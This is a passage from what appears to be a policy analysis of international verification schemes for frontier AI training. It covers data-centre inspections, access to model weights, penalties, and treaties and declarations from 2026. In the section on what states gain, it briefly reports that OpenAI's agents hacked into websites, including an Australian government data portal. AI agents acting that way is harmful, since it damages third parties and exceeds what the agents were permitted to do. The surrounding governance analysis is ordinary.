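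Interviews can fill some of the gaps left by missing logs. Inspectors would interview technicians separately, without their managers, and ask who was on call at night, which jobs crashed and who was allowed to restart them. A team that has made up a story about customer services will struggle to give consistent details about hundreds of small faults. But people may also contradict each other because they have forgotten or never knew, and a technician in an authoritarian state may be too frightened to answer. British trial inspections for the chemical treaty suggest that hosts should look up an answer they don't know rather than guess, because a wrong guess looks like a lie.

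If the team finds an unregistered model, it can test the model on site, on machines without a network connection. The size of the file gives the approximate number of parameters. A short set of tasks shows whether the model performs much better than its declared training compute could explain, and a comparison with registered models may show that it is only a copy of one of them. The inspectors don't need a full safety audit, which takes weeks or months, to establish that the developer should have registered the run.

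An inspection of a developer's office must rely more on documents. The building may contain no AI chips, but it will contain invoices from cloud companies, records of experiments and messages about deadlines. An invoice for 70 million chip-hours at an undeclared site abroad would be more useful than anything in the server room, and might justify a second request to another country.

The team is unlikely to find conclusive proof. Tucker expects that chemical weapons inspectors would rarely find filled munitions but might find a pattern of discrepancies. Inspectors of an AI cluster might similarly report that its logs for April to June are missing, that it used full power in those months, and that three technicians remember a job that nobody can identify. Council members would then have to judge whether a disk failure could explain all this.

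### Access without giving away the model

At a chemical plant, the host can limit laboratory analysis to whether particular chemicals are present, so inspectors can detect a nerve agent without learning a company's pesticide recipe. With AI, inspectors may need to examine the file the company most wants to protect. Two standard protections in the chemical annex, covering up computers and logging them off, would also make an AI inspection almost useless. The rules for AI have to specify which machines stay on and which queries inspectors must be allowed to run on them.

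The weights should never leave the site. The host could load them onto a trusted cluster, like those proposed for re-running training, and run test software that both sides have read and that returns only short answers. A thousand yes-or-no answers reveal at most 1,000 bits, while the weights in the example contain 8 trillion. This limit prevents inspectors from copying the weights, but short answers can still reveal small secrets, such as the number of parameters or an unusual design choice. The inspectors and the host therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the number of answers.

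Customer data, such as prompts, is easier to protect because inspectors rarely need to read it. To account for the chips, they need to know how many chip-hours each customer used and when. The operator can replace customers' names with codes, and inspectors can ask who a code refers to if that customer used enough computing for a large run. A customer might split its work between several accounts, so inspectors should also be able to check whether the same company pays for them.

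Military sites are the hardest case. Under the chemical convention, a host may protect national security and take account of constitutional limits on searches, but may not use either to conceal a violation. Tucker reports that one lesson of British trials at government facilities was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access. At a military data centre, inspectors could measure power at the substation, count covered racks and open a random selection of them. They could also check that only slow connections link the groups of chips, without learning which weapons programme uses them. Some governments will still refuse, and an agreement that exempts military sites would leave an obvious place to hide a training run.

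### Abuse, espionage and refusal

A state could request an inspection to disrupt a competitor in the week before a product launch. At a site with 100,000 chips, stopping all work for 84 hours costs about 17 million dollars in computing alone. The possible penalty under the chemical treaty, paying for some of the inspection, is small by comparison. An AI agreement could make the requesting state compensate the operator if the council finds the request abusive. On the figures above, even two independent signals are wrong more than a quarter of the time, so the council must distinguish abuse from an honest mistake. Otherwise, states will stop requesting inspections for fear of having to pay for every false alarm.

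Inspectors may also be spies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from inspection teams. The requesting state can propose an observer, but the inspected state may refuse, and the refusal is recorded in the inspection report.

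Excluding nationals of the requesting and inspected states would make AI inspection teams much harder to staff. If the United States requested an inspection in China, the team could include neither Americans nor Chinese, who make up a large share of the people with experience of frontier training. The inspectorate would have to train specialists from other countries years in advance. The exclusion is also weak protection against commercial espionage, because a Canadian inspector may later join an American AI company. A waiting period would reduce that risk but make the job less attractive.

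When a state refuses an inspection, other states can reasonably become more suspicious. Suppose that 80% of states with a hidden run refuse an inspection and 20% of innocent states do. After two signals, the odds of a hidden run were 256 to 99. A refusal multiplies those odds by four, which raises the probability to about 91%. But innocent states may refuse more often if the site is military, and a refusal is then much weaker evidence of a hidden run.

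The agreement should therefore treat refusal as a violation in itself, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea, but not as proof that a run exists. It should treat destroying logs after the notice the same way. How members can respond depends on the penalties they have agreed. A state that delays, uses every deadline and offers one covered rack after another is harder to deal with, since it can claim to be cooperating. A useful rule in the chemical treaty requires inspectors to assess the host's cooperation, so the council can see a pattern of obstruction even if no single step was a refusal.

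### Powers that exist today

The closest existing power is Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model either when the provider has given insufficient information or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Since August 2026, a provider that refuses has risked a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. No evaluation under this article appears to have become public.

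Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission examine a model it already knows about, but the Commission must send a request stating its reasons and a deadline. The article does not provide for surprise inspections of data centres. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave the AI Office wider powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, including the powers of a product-safety authority, which can make unannounced visits under general EU law. Those powers might get officials into a company's premises in Europe, but not into a warehouse outside Europe.

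China's rules for public generative AI services require providers to cooperate with government inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data. In the United States, a court can issue a search warrant if there is evidence of a crime such as chip smuggling, but secretly training a large model is not generally a crime. Export-control officers can visit foreign companies with the host's consent, as they did at Megaspeed in Singapore.

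All these powers belong to one government, which is unlikely to use them to expose its own secret project. But a government that wants to answer a foreign accusation against a private company could use them quickly and invite inspectors from the accusing country or a neutral one to watch. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to arrange inspections by mutual consent. Two governments could try such inspections for AI before they agreed on a treaty, and would learn whether their inspectors can work together while the host can still refuse.

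## Why states would join and what happens when one cheats

A government will open its data centres to foreign inspectors only if it expects something in return, and Canada, Kenya and China would each want something different. The penalties for cheating also affect members unequally. Losing access to foreign chips could cripple a small member's AI industry, but the threat would do little to deter the country that designs the chips.

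### What a state gains and gives up

The commercial gain goes mainly to countries with frontier developers. Their companies could register once, undergo one full audit and, with short local supplements, sell in every member state. Belfield expects multinational developers to push for this because they don't want to send slightly different information to a dozen governments.

Other countries would gain more from early warning. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. No known treaty obliges the United States to warn Australia about such an incident. An agreement could require a warning within a few hours.

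Assurance about rivals matters most to the United States and China. Suppose each government would delay a dangerous model by two months for testing if it knew the other was doing the same. Neither can see what the other is doing, so neither delays. Inspections could solve this problem. But if one government wants to be ahead whatever the other does, its rival would only learn from inspections how far behind it is.

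The evidence on which of these describes the two countries is mixed. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said in the same interview that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Both governments may therefore accept limits on some uses while competing hard on everything else.

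Membership fees would be small. The OPCW's annual budget of 83 million euros is less than the computing bill for one run of 10^26 FLOP. If an AI inspectorate had the same budget and charged a poor country 0.04% of it, that country would pay about 33,000 euros a year. The country would spend more on hiring a few people who can read an audit report.

The countries losing secrecy would mainly be the United States and China, and those such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that rent computing power to foreigners. All members would lose some freedom, because they could no longer protect a national champion from inspection or start a secret project in response to a rival's. A country without frontier developers would give up little today but would accept limits on any programme it may want later.

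### Four designs and their penalties

The International AI Organization that Trager, Harack and colleagues propose would judge a country's rules for civilian AI and how well it enforces them, and leave individual companies to the national regulator. Members could refuse imports that embody AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Belfield compares this with the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak rules against money laundering. The task force does not issue fines, but banks treat customers from a listed country as riskier, which gives that country's government a reason to change the law.

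Trade restrictions are harder to apply to AI, because a customs officer can't see which model helped to design a car. They could also hurt people with no influence over AI policy. If Kenya lacked the staff to pass certification, customs officers at Amsterdam airport might stop a Kenyan grower's flowers because the grower used an AI tool to plan deliveries. The importing country would probably also have to defend the ban under world trade rules. A ban on the models alone, and not on goods produced with their help, would be much easier to enforce.

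Belfield's International AI Agency would monitor companies and data centres more directly, as the IAEA monitors nuclear plants. States whose rules it had not certified could not import the most advanced chips. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote the technology by sharing research, skills and access to computing. That could attract countries with no frontier model to declare.

Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that states don't agree on the danger, that software is intangible and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that evaluations can build agreement, that frontier training needs conspicuous equipment, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. He also points out that the IAEA started small, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Today, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it.

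Belfield's argument about chips is strong for most countries but weak for the two that matter most, the United States and China. He notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with at least six manufacturers for each kind of nuclear equipment under export control. But the United States controls much of that chain and is very unlikely to cut itself off. China is building its own, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips that American licences allow them to buy. He thinks China's chip makers are probably many years behind. If he is right, the threat of a cutoff still has some force against China, though it will weaken as its chip makers catch up.

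Scholefield and colleagues would leave enforcement of their compute-threshold treaty to national AI safety institutes, which could pause development if audits found unacceptable risks. These institutes already exist and have tested models together, so this design would need fewer new institutions. However, a government's own institute may hesitate to pause development at a company the government favours. The treaty would therefore have to let institutes from other countries examine the evidence and force a decision.

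Some proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would reserve the most powerful training runs for a joint international laboratory. Members would share in the results, but companies and governments would have to hand over their most valuable project.

Willing states could form a club without creating a new agency. Members would accept one another's audits, share incident reports and suspend any member that broke the rules. Canada and Norway made a modest start in March 2026, when their ministers agreed to explore joint work on computing capacity and on frontier models with safety built in from the beginning (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026). A club can act quickly because few governments have to agree. Its harshest penalty is expulsion, which would worry a member only if the club had a large market or useful information.

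### Responses to a violation

A violation may be a clerical error, a company's fraud or a state's secret programme. A single penalty would be too harsh for the error or too weak for the programme, so the agreement needs several.

| Response | Who could apply it | Whom it would hurt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, with a fine if needed | The developer's home authority | The developer | The home government may itself be cheating |
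| Loss of audit recognition | Any state that had accepted the audits | The auditor's clients, or every developer in a suspended country | A state that sells no models abroad loses little |
| Market exclusion | The regulator in each market | The developer and its customers | It does not stop internal or military use |
| Limits on chips or cloud services | States with chip makers, equipment makers or cloud companies | Businesses, hospitals and universities in the target country, and the sellers | Installed chips keep working |
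| Referral to a political body | The treaty's members or governing board | The state as a whole | Powerful states can block action |

Most cases should end with a correction. If a developer reported 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the logs show 1.4 × 10^26, the home authority can demand an explanation and correct the record. Other members should step in if that authority refuses to investigate, or if the developer underreports again a year later.

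A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with the profit from cheating and the chance of getting caught. If the company loses the profit when caught, the condition is:

penalty > profit × (1 − chance of detection) / chance of detection

Suppose a hidden run is worth 2 billion dollars to a company with annual turnover of 50 billion. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty has to exceed 6 billion to deter it. The maximum EU fine of 3% of turnover would be 1.5 billion, which would be enough only if the chance of detection rose above 57%. Spending on inspectors may therefore deter more than a higher fine. Exclusion from a market that brings in a fifth of the company's turnover would cost it up to 10 billion dollars a year in sales. These penalties would do little to deter a government that believes a secret model will give it a military advantage.

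If the European Commission used its power to take a model off the EU market, the model's customers would suffer too. A hospital that has built its booking system on the model, for example, would need time to replace it. An exclusion order should therefore normally give existing customers a few months to switch, unless the model itself is dangerous.

Chip restrictions work slowly, so they would hold back a country's later models much more than the one in dispute. After its suppliers cut it off, a country with 100,000 H100s can still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, after two years the same chips could train models that would need 800,000 chips today.

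Limits on cloud services take effect at once and affect people who had nothing to do with the violation. The European AI Forum, an industry group, said in its press release *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) that the US government had directed that foreign nationals be blocked from Anthropic's most advanced models. The group was campaigning for European computing capacity, so its account needs confirmation, but countries that depend on foreign suppliers commonly fear losing access. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister compared computing power to an emergency reserve and argued that a country should know where an essential resource comes from, who controls it and what happens if access ends. Dependent countries may refuse to join an agreement whose penalties include a cut-off unless it exempts hospitals and other essential services.

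A penalised state can also retaliate. After the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Members would have to agree beforehand to help any state that faced retaliation for applying a penalty.

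A treaty's governing body could refer the most serious cases to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006. The United States and China can both veto a resolution, so this route works only against other states that neither of them protects. Members can also impose penalties themselves. In 2021, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, which isolated its government but did not uncover its hidden weapons.

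Every penalty needs published conditions for ending it. A state that admits inspectors, registers the hidden model and hands over the training records should recover its rights by a fixed date. Otherwise it has no reason to stop hiding the run once the penalties have begun.

### What governments had signed by late 2026

Governments issued several texts on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, but none creates a scheme of this kind. The table is based on press accounts.

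| Text | Registration of training runs | Audits or evaluations | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September | Nothing reported | Leaders ask developers for mandatory testing and independent evaluations | Leaders ask UN members to explore an institution that could enable it |
| US-China agreement, September | Nothing reported | Nothing reported, though Bessent later expected an exchange of testing practices | Nothing reported |
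| Paris Call, November | Nothing reported | Developers promise to make evaluation by qualified outsiders possible | No inspections reported, but signatories will study a cooperation mechanism |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Signatories will cooperate against theft and smuggling of AI technology |

The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September. Hindustan Times reported 22 endorsements, including from the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The call proposes a UN institution that would work on standards and verification, and could convene governments when an AI system crosses a defined capability threshold. The text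 does not set that threshold and is not binding.

In the Paris Call of 9 November, developers promised to publish known risks and to have a way of shutting their models down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Signatories agreed to put non-sensitive evaluation results into a public repository, in a standard format. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. A shared format for results would be a useful first piece of a mutual recognition system.

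Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists ten companies and four non-profit or research organisations as signatories. Some reports give fewer companies because they count the seven that sent executives to the meeting. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting but did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed either and that enforcement was unclear.

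The list of companies is more impressive than the list of governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the US government did not. Sakana AI of Japan and Black Forest Labs of Germany also signed. Governments had been easier to attract to a much broader text, a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. At an earlier Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The United States and Britain refused, and a British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

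The United States and China agreed separately in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue on AI. By mid-November the channel was still not working, and warnings depended on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, a hacked power company and a market crash would require different officials.

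Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent described an understanding on military decisions, but no public text explains how either side would check it. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

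Trump also told other leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that the absence of global governance was an "enormous risk". For now, Trump's position rules out a UN agency with power over American developers, but it leaves some room for bilateral warnings, exchanges of test methods and voluntary promises such as the White House Accord.

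The United States uses international agreements to protect its supply chains. It announced the San Francisco Declaration in mid-November with nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates backed both this declaration and the Call for Control, so governments can work with the United States and still ask for international oversight.

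### Whether a partial scheme is worth having

Sceptics argue that a scheme without both the United States and China would miss most of the runs that matter. The six governments that signed the Paris Call have jurisdiction over developers such as Mistral AI and Cohere, but not over the largest known American and Chinese developers. Members would reveal their own plans and learn little about a secret project in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. They could also fall behind if the scheme slowed their companies down.

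The treaty banning anti-personnel mines supports this worry. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined, but gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. An agreement that takes away something its members may need for defence can lose members if a dangerous neighbour stays outside.

How far this objection applies to AI depends on what members have to do. A limit on training like the one Scher and colleagues propose would make a member give up its lead, or its chance of catching up. Registration has a much smaller effect, because a company can file a notice while it prepares the run. An audit could delay a release by some weeks if it starts late, but a company that is six months ahead of its closest rival and waits one month for an audit is still five months ahead. The objection is therefore strong against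 a partial ban and fairly weak against a partial register, provided that the register doesn't send sensitive details abroad.

Supporters of partial schemes point to the power of a large market. The EU's duties apply to any company that sells a general-purpose model there, wherever it trained the model, and the AI Office has sent formal requests to dozens of developers. A company that earns billions in Europe will usually prefer filing a notice to leaving the market. The EU could go further and require an accredited audit as a condition of sale, without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

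Companies sometimes stay out of a market rather than accept its rules. In 2024, Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The EU has since postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems, though industry and several member states wanted the delay for their own reasons. Even a determined regulator has no leverage over a model that a company uses only internally or sells only to its own country's army.

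Earlier treaties suggest that partial schemes can grow, but their founders usually included the most important states. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with both superpowers but without France and China, which joined in 1992. The founders of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, included the United States and the European Community, which produced a large share of those chemicals. The protocol restricted trade with outsiders and later offered poorer countries money. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An AI club that included neither the United States nor China would have a large market but few of the frontier AI developers.

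Such a club could still build tools that a wider agreement would need. The AI institutes' joint tests have shown how much results depend on language and method, and American states have copied and adapted one another's laws without a federal statute. Members could try a common register, inspect a data centre by invitation and learn whether their auditors agree. If the United States and China later wanted a treaty after a serious accident, they would not have to invent these procedures in a few weeks. They might still reject them, because great powers rarely like rules they did not help write.

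Direct talks between the two could advance at the same time. FIIA, a Finnish foreign-policy institute, sees mutual risk reduction as a pragmatic starting point for great powers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both may be right, since a working incident channel requires far less trust than an inspection. It could also help each side find out whether the other reports bad news honestly.

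States without frontier developers have the most to gain from a partial scheme but the least power to shape it. Kenya could get audit findings, incident warnings and tests in Kiswahili that it couldn't afford alone. In return it could offer votes at the UN, inspectors who are neither American nor Chinese, and customers for models that pass the audits. Malaysia has more to bargain with because companies want to build data centres there, but it also needs American chips and might lose the data centres if it demanded inspections that Washington opposed. A club that wants such countries to join will have to offer them computing power or a share in its testing facilities, because warnings alone won't make up for what they could lose.
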